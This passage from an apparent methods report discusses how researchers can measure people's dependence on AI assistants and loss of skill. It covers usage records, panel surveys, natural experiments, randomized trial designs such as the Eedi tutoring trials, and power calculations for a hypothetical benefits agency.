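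The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common over the year, particularly from about June 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. The trend is hard to interpret because the people who give ratings may have changed. For example, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may have rated conversations to complain about such mistakes, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the sample.

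### What usage records leave out

Suppose the records at the benefits agency show that a caseworker has stopped asking the assistant about student grants. The caseworker may have learned the rules, stopped checking them, or started asking another chatbot at home. The records would look the same in all three cases, but an unassisted test would show whether the caseworker knows the rules.

Usage records also don't show how long a change in belief lasts. Someone who types "you've convinced me" may have changed their mind for a year or for ten minutes, and most people don't type anything like that. The records end when a person stops using the assistant. Some people may have stopped because it was harming them, and others because they no longer needed it.

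Privacy protection limits the evidence further. *Who's in Charge?* judged each conversation separately, although dependence usually shows across many conversations. Its signs of dependency included distress about message limits and remarks about being unable to cope without Claude. A person who had lost the ability to write a report but never mentioned it would show neither. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, even the model's topic labels improved substantially when it had information from the same person's other conversations.

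Researchers outside the companies can ask people for their records. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people sold through a data company. If someone shares histories from both assistants, researchers could see when they move from one to the other. But people who are willing to sell their conversations may differ from those who aren't, and sellers may hold back their most personal ones.

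A model could also estimate a person's loneliness or dependence from what they type. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are at best weak approximations that hold only in particular contexts, and recommend collecting conversations together with established measures of the outcome. Phang and colleagues did this on a small scale, with about 400 people who had both survey answers and enough conversations in English. Classifiers found more of the emotional signs in the conversations of those who called ChatGPT a friend. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, but not that they can measure one person accurately.

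### Why rising use is not proof of dependence

Average use can rise without anyone using the assistant more. Suppose 100 people join in January. Half have 2 conversations a week and the other half have 10, so the average is 6. If all the light users leave by June and the others still have 10 conversations a week, the average rises to 10.

People also use a product more when it improves or when they find new uses for it. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the growth in ChatGPT messages unrelated to work came from existing users. These users may have become dependent, but they may also have found that ChatGPT could plan meals and edit pictures.

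Someone who uses an assistant once a month, for a calculation they can no longer do, may be more dependent on it than someone who uses it 20 times a day for tasks they could easily do alone. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to see what happens when people go without the assistant, as Zhao and colleagues did in their abstinence experiment. Low use is also hard to interpret. Khanmigo's message logs showed that students seldom asked for help, but researchers needed the mathematics tests to find out whether the students were learning.

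### Surveys that follow the same people

Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can measure loneliness or well-being directly and include people who have stopped using a product. Researchers still have to determine whether chatbot use makes people lonely or lonely people seek out chatbots, which the trial by Fang and colleagues left open. Another factor, such as a divorce, could also cause both loneliness and chatbot use.

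Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using it. People who had used it more intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those still using it heavily had lower well-being.

The researchers adjusted for well-being in the first survey. In effect, they compared people who started with the same level of well-being, so the result does not simply reflect unhappier people using the chatbot more from the beginning. But they measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, so a person who lost a close friend in the eighth month, for example, might have become unhappy first and turned to the chatbot afterwards. Use at the start did not reliably predict later well-being once they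 adjusted for later use.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates don't support their conclusion that less time with other people mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. In their analysis of how intensively people used chatbots, one standard deviation (SD) more use went with well-being that was 0.02 SD lower through less time with other people and 0.06 SD lower for other reasons. The second estimate could be due to chance, but it is three times as large as the first. They asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether it had fallen.

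Dropout is another weakness, since 63% of the original participants did not return. Most of the dropout probably had little to do with chatbots, because nearly 60% of participants were no longer active on the recruitment website. However, the people who returned had started with lower well-being and used chatbots less intensively. The researchers corrected for this by estimating each person's chance of returning, partly from how many tasks they had previously completed on the website. The correction works better for differences the researchers recorded than for those they didn't, such as a new relationship that left someone with no time for either chatbots or surveys.

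Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. The repeated surveys let them test whether changes in chatbot use came before changes in loneliness or the other way round.

The study's results depended on how it measured loneliness. When people rated their emotional isolation on a single question, greater use of chatbots for social purposes predicted greater loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted greater chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not reliably predict later connection. The study therefore somewhat supports the idea that lonely people seek out chatbots, but its evidence that chatbots make people lonelier comes from a single question.

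Knowing which change came first still does not establish cause. Someone who moves to a new city might start talking to a chatbot in the first week and feel lonely only a few months later, having made no friends. The chatbot use would come first even if it had no effect on the loneliness. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the study as exploratory, which is another reason to wait for a replication.

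### Whether questionnaires capture dependence

A panel survey of dependence would need a questionnaire that measures it well, and existing ones may not. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but on average even they disagreed with the statements in existing dependence scales.

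| Statement | Scale | Typical answer, dependent | Typical answer, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| I rely too much on AI chatbots | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| I feel uneasy, anxious or upset when I cannot use them | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| I always need them to be available | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| I could not bear to lose access | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |

Existing scales draw largely on clinical ideas about addiction and emotional dependence. Only five of the 74 participants reported using chatbots for companionship. Participants more often described relying on them for schoolwork or decisions, and some felt their skills were fading. The trial by Fang and colleagues used two of these scales, so it could have missed any practical dependence of this kind.

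Researchers could still use the scales to track changes over time, because people who called themselves dependent scored higher on many of the statements. But someone who scores below the midpoint may also be dependent.

The mismatch also doesn't show that people's own judgment is the better measure. The 74 typically used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but their sessions did not reliably differ in length. Participants regarded frequent use as part of dependence, so the difference in frequency partly reflects how they defined the word. A survey at the benefits agency could ask something more specific, such as whether caseworkers could finish today's claims if the assistant stopped working. The planned days without the assistant would then show how accurate their answers were.

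### Natural experiments

Sometimes a company or an employer changes an AI system for everyone at once, and researchers can compare people before and after the change. Researchers call this a natural experiment because they did not arrange the change. It can include people who would never volunteer to give up an assistant.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts. They compared the 30 days before each of two updates with the 30 days after. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than the model they were used to.

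The best-known natural experiment on skill involves a detection tool, not a chatbot. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. Looking only at examinations done without AI, they compared the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

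| Change | Before | After | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika update | 13% of posts negative | 38% | Without the update, similar people would have kept posting in a similar mood |
| GPT-5 introduced | 20% of posts negative | 33% | The same, and OpenAI's advance publicity had not already affected the mood |
| AI introduced in colonoscopy | Adenomas found in 28.4% of unassisted examinations | 22.4% | Without AI, patients, workload and other conditions would have led to the same detection rate |

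Forum posts are a doubtful sample of users because upset people have more reason to write. Suppose a forum normally has 1,000 posts a month, of which 130 are negative. If an update brings in 400 extra complaints and nothing else changes, the negative share rises from 13% to 38% (530 of 1,400 posts). The complaints would be real, but the increase would not show what share of users was upset.

The content of the posts is better evidence of dependence than the percentages are. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health. The updates therefore probably revealed some existing dependence. De Freitas cautions that the study analysed people's language and did not assess their health, and that Reddit users are not typical of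 the population.

The colonoscopy study measured how well doctors performed without the tool in their ordinary work, which chatbot records cannot show. The fall of six percentage points in adenoma detection is also large enough to matter to patients. But the centres became much busier, going from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas whether or not they have used AI. A comparison with similar centres that had become busier but had not yet introduced AI would have helped to show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

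## Random assignment inside an iterative study

A team that is still revising an assistant can make fair comparisons by randomly assigning who gets which version, or when they get it. Four designs combine random assignment with revision. Health researchers have used all four, since they often have to improve a programme with many parts while testing whether it works.

| Design | What chance decides | What it estimates best |
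|---|---|---|
| Factorial experiment | Which combination of features each person or office gets | What each feature adds, and whether features help or hinder one another |
| Sequential trial | What to try next with people who did not respond to the first step | Which series of steps works best |
| Micro-randomized trial | How the assistant behaves on each occasion | The immediate effect of one behaviour |
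| Stepped-wedge trial | When each site starts | The effect of introducing a design everywhere |

### Several features at once

A factorial experiment tests every combination of two or more features, as the agency did when it paired two drafting screens with two models. Suppose the agency is considering three features: a required first draft, a link to the rule behind each decision, and weekly feedback on errors. Researchers assign three offices to each of the eight possible combinations. To estimate the effect of the required draft, they compare all 12 offices that have it with the 12 that don't, whatever their other features. They do the same for the links and the feedback, so they can estimate all three effects with 24 offices about as precisely as they could estimate one. The margin of error is twice as large when they estimate whether one feature works better alongside another, so measuring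 that equally well would take four times as many offices.

Linda Collins made such experiments part of a "multiphase optimization strategy". *Guidance on selecting a translational framework for intervention development* describes how a team first pilots the parts of an intervention, then runs an experiment on them, and finally tests the improved package. The team weighs effectiveness against cost and ease of delivery, so the agency might drop a feature that adds half a point of accuracy but takes half an hour a day. According to *Tutorial for Using Control Systems Engineering to Optimize Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions*, teams decide what will count as success or failure before the experiment starts. Setting these criteria in advance would help with Dede's complaint about designs that never fail.

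The final test matters because components chosen for their good results usually owe some of those results to luck. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* summarizes research on quitting smoking in which a programme built from the components that had worked in factorial experiments then beat recommended standard care in a randomized trial.

All the groups in a factorial experiment run in the same months, so a change in the eligibility rules should affect them about equally. But if the team uses the same offices again, the effects of an earlier version can carry over. Caseworkers who learned to compare decisions in spring may keep doing so in summer after losing the drafting requirement, which would make the requirement look less useful than it is. The team can balance the next lottery so that the offices that used each earlier version are split equally among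 the new ones, but it will then be measuring effects on people who have already used an earlier version.

### A second step for people who do not respond

Some caseworkers will write token drafts whatever the screen looks like, and the team has to decide what to try with them next. In *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, Murphy (2005) recommended random assignment at this point too. In a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial, researchers randomly assign everyone to a first step and later randomly assign different second steps to those who have not responded.

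Murphy points out that the effects of a treatment may be delayed, so the first step with the best early results may not lead to the best outcome. Suppose a drafting requirement gets 70% of caseworkers to compare decisions within six weeks, while a one-minute wait before help appears gets only 60% to do so. Supervisors then give feedback to the rest. If the feedback leads 20% of the remaining caseworkers in the drafting group and 60% of those in the waiting group to compare decisions, the totals are 76% and 84%. A team that dropped the waiting version after six weeks would miss the better strategy.

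Carry-over from the first step is part of what a sequential trial measures. Time trends do little harm if the team compares the second-step options with each other over the same weeks. Comparing caseworkers with their own earlier behaviour would be misleading, because people who wrote token drafts in an unusually busy month will probably do better the next month anyway.

Researchers can also reassign whole sites. *The economics of adaptations to evidence-based practices* describes a trial in community clinics that were introducing a treatment for mood disorders. When clinics did not respond to basic training and technical help, the researchers randomly assigned them to further support. The most cost-effective approach was to start with low-cost support and add more where clinics needed it.

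The agency has few offices for this. If 10 of the 24 failed to respond, the second lottery would compare two groups of five. If the share of real drafts varies between offices with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the team could reliably detect only differences of about 24 points or more. That is good enough for choosing between ways to get drafts written but of little use for measuring skill.

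### A different assistant from one claim to the next

In *Microrandomized trials*, Klasnja and colleagues describe the micro-randomized trial, a design for phone apps that try to offer support at the right moment. In their study of HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, they could randomize each participant up to 210 times in 42 days, according to *Evaluation Methods Applied to Digital Health Interventions*.

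At the agency, the assistant could ask for a draft on a random half of all claims. If each caseworker handles ten claims a day, four weeks would produce 48,000 random assignments, enough to detect small differences in how often people correct the assistant's mistakes on the spot.

It would show much less about skill after nine months. *MCMTC* explains that micro-randomized trials suit effects that appear within hours, while sequential trials suit outcomes measured after weeks or months. A caseworker who learns a rule by drafting one claim can apply it to the next, whether or not the assistant asks for a draft. Drafting could even teach everyone a great deal while accuracy stayed equal between claims where the assistant asked for a draft and claims where it didn't.

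A gradual rise in accuracy would not bias the comparison, since claims are randomly assigned to both conditions throughout. Researchers can also check whether an effect wears off. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, for example, is a protocol for a trial that tests whether people get used to reminders or tire of them. If some caseworkers type token drafts, the study measures the effect of asking for a draft, known as the intent-to-treat effect. *Realizing the potential of mobile interventions for education* notes that this may still be the more useful figure in practice.

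A planned study of a mental health app comes close to being an iterative study with random assignment. Its protocol, *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, describes a four-week trial of Wysa for Chronic Pain with and without well-timed prompts, and interviews with some of the participants. The researchers will then use what they learn to design a 12-week micro-randomized trial.

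### Starting one group of offices at a time

An agency that has already decided to give every office the assistant may refuse a control group that never gets it. Researchers can instead randomize the order in which offices start. *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Hussey and Hughes, 2007) describes a trial planned for 24 county health districts in Washington State. Every six months, six more districts would adopt a new way of getting treatment to the partners of people with sexually transmitted infections. Researchers would survey every district before the first six started and during each six-month interval afterward.

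Applied to the agency, their model of the average score in office *i* during period *j* is

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \theta X_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall level, α is the office's usual difference from it, and β is whatever affects every office in that period. X is 1 if the office has the assistant and 0 if it doesn't, θ is the assistant's effect, and e is random error.

Leaving out β would be a serious mistake because more offices have the assistant in later periods. Suppose 24 offices start using the assistant in four steps over five periods. Suppose also that the assistant has no effect, but accuracy rises by 1 point per period for other reasons. Comparing each office's average accuracy before and after it starts would show a false gain of 2.5 points.

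Slow effects cause a different problem, because the basic model assumes that the full effect appears as soon as an office gets the assistant. Hussey and Hughes calculated that a delay makes a real effect harder to detect, and that extra measurements at the end only partly make up for it. They recommend periods long enough for the full effect to develop. With five periods in nine months, each would last less than eight weeks, which is probably too short for skills to change much. Five six-month periods would take two and a half years. By the last period every office has the assistant, so no office is left for comparison.

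A stepped-wedge design is poorly suited to an assistant that is still being revised. If the team improves the assistant between steps, the offices that start later get a better version, and θ, the treatment effect, becomes an average across versions. Hussey and Hughes consider the design particularly useful for interventions that have already worked in individually randomized trials. The agency should therefore use it only when extending a finished assistant to more offices.

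### The Eedi and Google DeepMind trials

Eedi and Google DeepMind have tested an AI tutor for Eedi's mathematics platform in two successive trials. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports the first, which involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 over seven weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a written hint after a mistake and 74 to receive tutoring by text. Each time a student in the tutoring group needed help, the platform randomly chose between a human tutor and LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM and could change it.

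| Help after a mistake | Same question correct on second try | First question of next topic correct |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The 5.5-point lead of LearnLM over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points.

Switching between human and AI tutoring let the researchers compare both with the same students, which suited a small trial. But the LearnLM Team acknowledge that it hid any cumulative effect, because students in the tutoring group received both. Some tutors also said in interviews that they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these in their own sessions, this carry-over would shrink the measured difference between human and AI tutoring.

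The second trial began in spring 2026. The trial's public registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), lists a planned sample of 1,200 students. Eedi's *Launched* reports that 1,525 took part.

| | 2025 trial | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 165 students in 5 schools | 1,525 students in 10 schools |
| Length | 7 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Random assignment | Students to hints or tutoring, then each tutoring session to a human or AI | Each student to one condition throughout |
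| Conditions | Hints, human tutor, AI tutor | Videos and practice, human tutor, AI tutor, AI tutor with the student's learning history |
| Main outcomes | Later questions on Eedi | STAR Maths, a standardized test from another company |

These changes let the researchers measure effects that build up over a term, using a test that Eedi did not write. The new design doesn't remove the carry-over among tutors, though. According to the registration, tutors will move between conditions from day to day, so they can still take ideas from the AI into sessions without it.

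The trial mainly compares the two AI versions, to find out whether knowing a student's history helps. The registration gives a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, assuming the first STAR test explains half the variation in the second. By the usual formula, the planned groups of 375 would give only about 49%. The 58.6% figure fits groups of about 475, the size they would be if 1,525 students were divided in the same proportions. Either way, the trial could easily miss a difference of 0.1 SD, which is larger than the yearly gain in the Khanmigo trial.

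Eedi promised results in summer 2026 but does not appear to have published them by early December. A disappointing result would not rule out benefits that take longer to appear. Eedi's *AI in Education #7* describes an earlier two-year trial of the platform, without the AI tutor, among 3,448 students. That trial found no clear difference after six months, but gains of 0.17 SD after 12 months and about 0.3 SD after 24.

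*Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026), a registration from Harvard University, describes the next trial in Britain, which runs for the whole 2026–27 school year. The trial randomly assigns entire year groups in 28 schools to Eedi's AI tutor or to their usual teaching. Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026) describes a year-long evaluation with at least 500 students in two American school districts.

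Across the British trials, the researchers first randomized sessions, then students, then year groups. Each step makes it easier to study slow effects and limit carry-over, but requires many more people.

### What 240 caseworkers can show

Suppose the agency's lottery gives 12 offices the assistant that asks for a draft first and 12 the one that shows its decision straight away. It assigns whole offices because colleagues who sit together would soon share habits, and perhaps screens. But people in the same office also tend to get similar scores, since they have the same supervisor and workload, so ten people in one office provide less information than ten in different offices. The correction for this, called the design effect, is

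$$1 + (n-1)\rho = 1 + (10-1)\times 0.05 = 1.45$$

where n is the number of people per office and ρ is the correlation between scores within an office. The 240 caseworkers therefore count as about 166 independent people (240 ÷ 1.45). With two equal groups, the smallest effect that the study has an 80% chance of detecting is

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{4}{165.5}} \approx 0.44\text{ SD}$$

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% threshold of statistical significance, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.

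An effect of 0.44 SD would be larger than most effects in the long trials. Detecting an effect of 0.07 SD, about the yearly gain with Khanmigo, would take about 6,400 independent people, or 9,280 people grouped in offices of ten.

Testing people before the study starts reduces these numbers, because researchers can adjust for differences that already existed. If the first test explains half the variation in final scores, the study needs half as many people. The table assumes that the first test explains the same share of the variation between offices as within them.

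| Variation explained by first test | Smallest effect detectable with 240 caseworkers | Caseworkers needed to detect 0.07 SD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 SD | 9,280 |
| 30% | 0.36 SD | About 6,500 |
| 50% | 0.31 SD | 4,640 |

A short first test will explain less than half the variation in scores on a later test. Suppose scores on a test of 80 claims have a standard deviation of 9 points. Luck in individual answers would typically move a person's score up or down by about 5 points from one such test to the next, even if their skill stayed the same. The first test could then explain at most about half the variation in the second, or only about 30% if the tests had 40 claims. Real changes in skill over nine months would lower both figures.

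With the longer test, 0.31 SD is about 3 points of accuracy. So the study could detect the 5-point advantage of drafting first in the earlier example, but would probably miss a 2-point advantage.

Adding offices helps more than adding people to the same offices. Goel's trial, for example, has 84 year groups with an average of about 168 pupils. If the correlation within a year group is 0.1, the design effect is 17.7, and the roughly 14,000 pupils provide about as much information as 800 independent pupils would, before adjusting for earlier scores. With that adjustment, Goel expects to be able to detect effects of 0.17 to 0.24 SD.

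An agency with no more offices to add to its study could pool its results with other agencies. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, recommend repeating small, quick trials as a product changes and combining the results. They call these trials "micro-randomised", but each student is randomized only once, not repeatedly as in the design by Klasnja and colleagues. Four studies the size of the agency's could together detect an average effect of about 0.15 SD, but that average would be meaningful only if the agencies' assistants were similar enough.

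In their own trial of Medly, an AI tutor for school science, 30.7% of the 929 students had not taken the final test after four weeks, including 33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of those with Medly. If 30% of the caseworkers missed the final test, then in a design without a first test the smallest detectable effect would rise from 0.44 to 0.49 SD. Bias from unequal dropout between the groups would be a greater danger than this loss of precision.

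### A nine-month schedule

The agency can spend the first three months getting caseworkers to compare decisions, which is the first link in its conjecture map, and the next six months measuring what happens to their skill.

| Weeks | What happens | Rule set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Caseworkers help define the problem, give consent and take an unassisted test; a lottery then assigns the offices | Delay the lottery until at least 90% have taken the test |
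| 1–4 | Twelve offices try the first drafting screen | Revise if fewer than half the caseworkers write real drafts |
| 5–8 | The same offices try a second version, with two wordings of the request chosen at random for each claim | Keep the wording that produces more real drafts; revise again if fewer than half write them |
| 9–12 | The same offices try a third version | Drop the requirement if fewer than half write real drafts |
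| 13 | Everyone takes a second unassisted test | Freeze both versions of the assistant |
| 14–37 | Each office has six randomly timed days without the assistant | Pause if wrong decisions on real claims rise by 3 percentage points |
| 38–39 | Everyone takes the final unassisted test and the test of calibrated trust | Publish the result whatever it is |
| 52 | Everyone takes a follow-up test | Include people who have stopped using the assistant |

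The researchers hold the lottery before the first cycle so that events during the revisions cannot make the groups unequal. The final comparison therefore includes the effects of three months with unfinished versions. They should adjust for the test taken before the study starts rather than the one in week 13, because by then drafting may already have changed people's scores.

During weeks 14 to 37, each office goes without the assistant on one randomly chosen working day in every four weeks. Caseworkers know these days are coming but learn the date only that morning, so they can't save up easy claims. The researchers compare the number of errors and completed claims on these days with the numbers on ordinary days in the same office. If a manager cancels a no-assistant day in an emergency, the researchers still count it as a no-assistant day, because excluding it would remove the days on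 which the office most needed the assistant.

This test of dependence is more precise than the test of skill. Each group has 12 offices, and each office works six days without the assistant, which gives 72 such days per version. If an office's output varies from day to day by 15% of its usual level, the study could detect a difference of about 7 percentage points in how much output the two groups lose. The smallest detectable difference would be somewhat larger if some offices cope much better than others. The six days are only 5% of the working days in the period, so they give caseworkers little extra practice.

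Nobody who can change the assistant should see the skill results before the end. Checking them three times and stopping at the first significant difference would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to around 10%. A monitor from outside the team should check real claims for wrong decisions throughout, because those errors can make claimants lose their benefits.

If the supplier withdraws the model despite an agreement to keep it, offices can switch by lottery. *StudentBench* (2026), which compared AI and human tutors, did something similar by adding new AI tutors to the random assignment as they became available. Researchers who do this should compare a new model only with others assigned in the same weeks. Otherwise, differences between early and late participants could look like differences between models.

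After week 39, the agency may want to give all caseworkers the same version of the assistant. The follow-up test would then show whether any difference in skill lasts.

### Consent and practitioners' time

In the first Eedi trial, every student consented, knowing that AI might help the tutors. In the Medly trial, headteachers consented on behalf of their schools. Harrison and colleagues argue that asking parents for consent can bias a sample, and describe the activities as low-risk and routine. This reasoning is much weaker for a nine-month study that tests employees for lost skill and takes their tools away. Caseworkers may also find it hard to refuse their employer, so someone else should ask for their consent, and managers should not learn who declined or see individual scores.

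Caseworkers cannot consent at the start to changes that nobody has thought of yet. The team should explain which kinds of change it expects, and ask for consent again before it collects a new kind of data, such as keystrokes, or adds a new burden. It doesn't need to ask again about a reworded button. When it does ask again, it should ask both groups at the same time. If only the drafting offices had another chance to leave, they would probably lose more people than the other offices, and the comparison would be less reliable, as it was in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

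*Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* lists the burden of frequent check-ins among the main difficulties of long studies. At the agency, though, the intervention would take more time than the research. Giving 240 people four two-hour tests takes 1,920 hours. If drafting adds three minutes to each of ten claims a day, that comes to 7,200 hours for 120 caseworkers over weeks 14 to 37. The agency has to lower its targets to make room for this extra work. If it lowers them only in the drafting offices, the trial will measure the combined effect of drafting and lighter targets.

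Researchers also should not expect busy practitioners to report everything they are asked to. In the Medly trial, teachers were asked to complete a survey about how they had used the tutor, but they returned it for only six of the 39 classroom trials. Automatic records and short visits would probably provide more complete information.

### Access and independence

The agency should settle access in its contract with the supplier, while it can still bargain. It needs conversation records that show the time, the claim, the drafting screen and the exact model version, and the supplier's promise to keep that version available for all 39 weeks. It also needs the right to publish without the supplier's approval. Harrison and colleagues recommend recording how people used a product as well as its version, because a tutor meant for homework may end up being used in lessons.

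Eedi has taken several useful steps towards independence. It publicly registered its second trial, chose another company's test as the main outcome, promised to publish whatever it finds, and says an independent team will do the analysis. But the registration lists Eedi Labs as the principal investigator's affiliation, and Google DeepMind's own ethics committee reviewed the first trial, which tested Google's model.

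An outside funder can separate these roles further. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces trials for 2027 that include Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Research organizations and universities will run the trials, and two of the three will test pupils one to three weeks after the pupils use the tools. At the benefits agency, the outsiders who score the tests could also run the lottery and hold the data.
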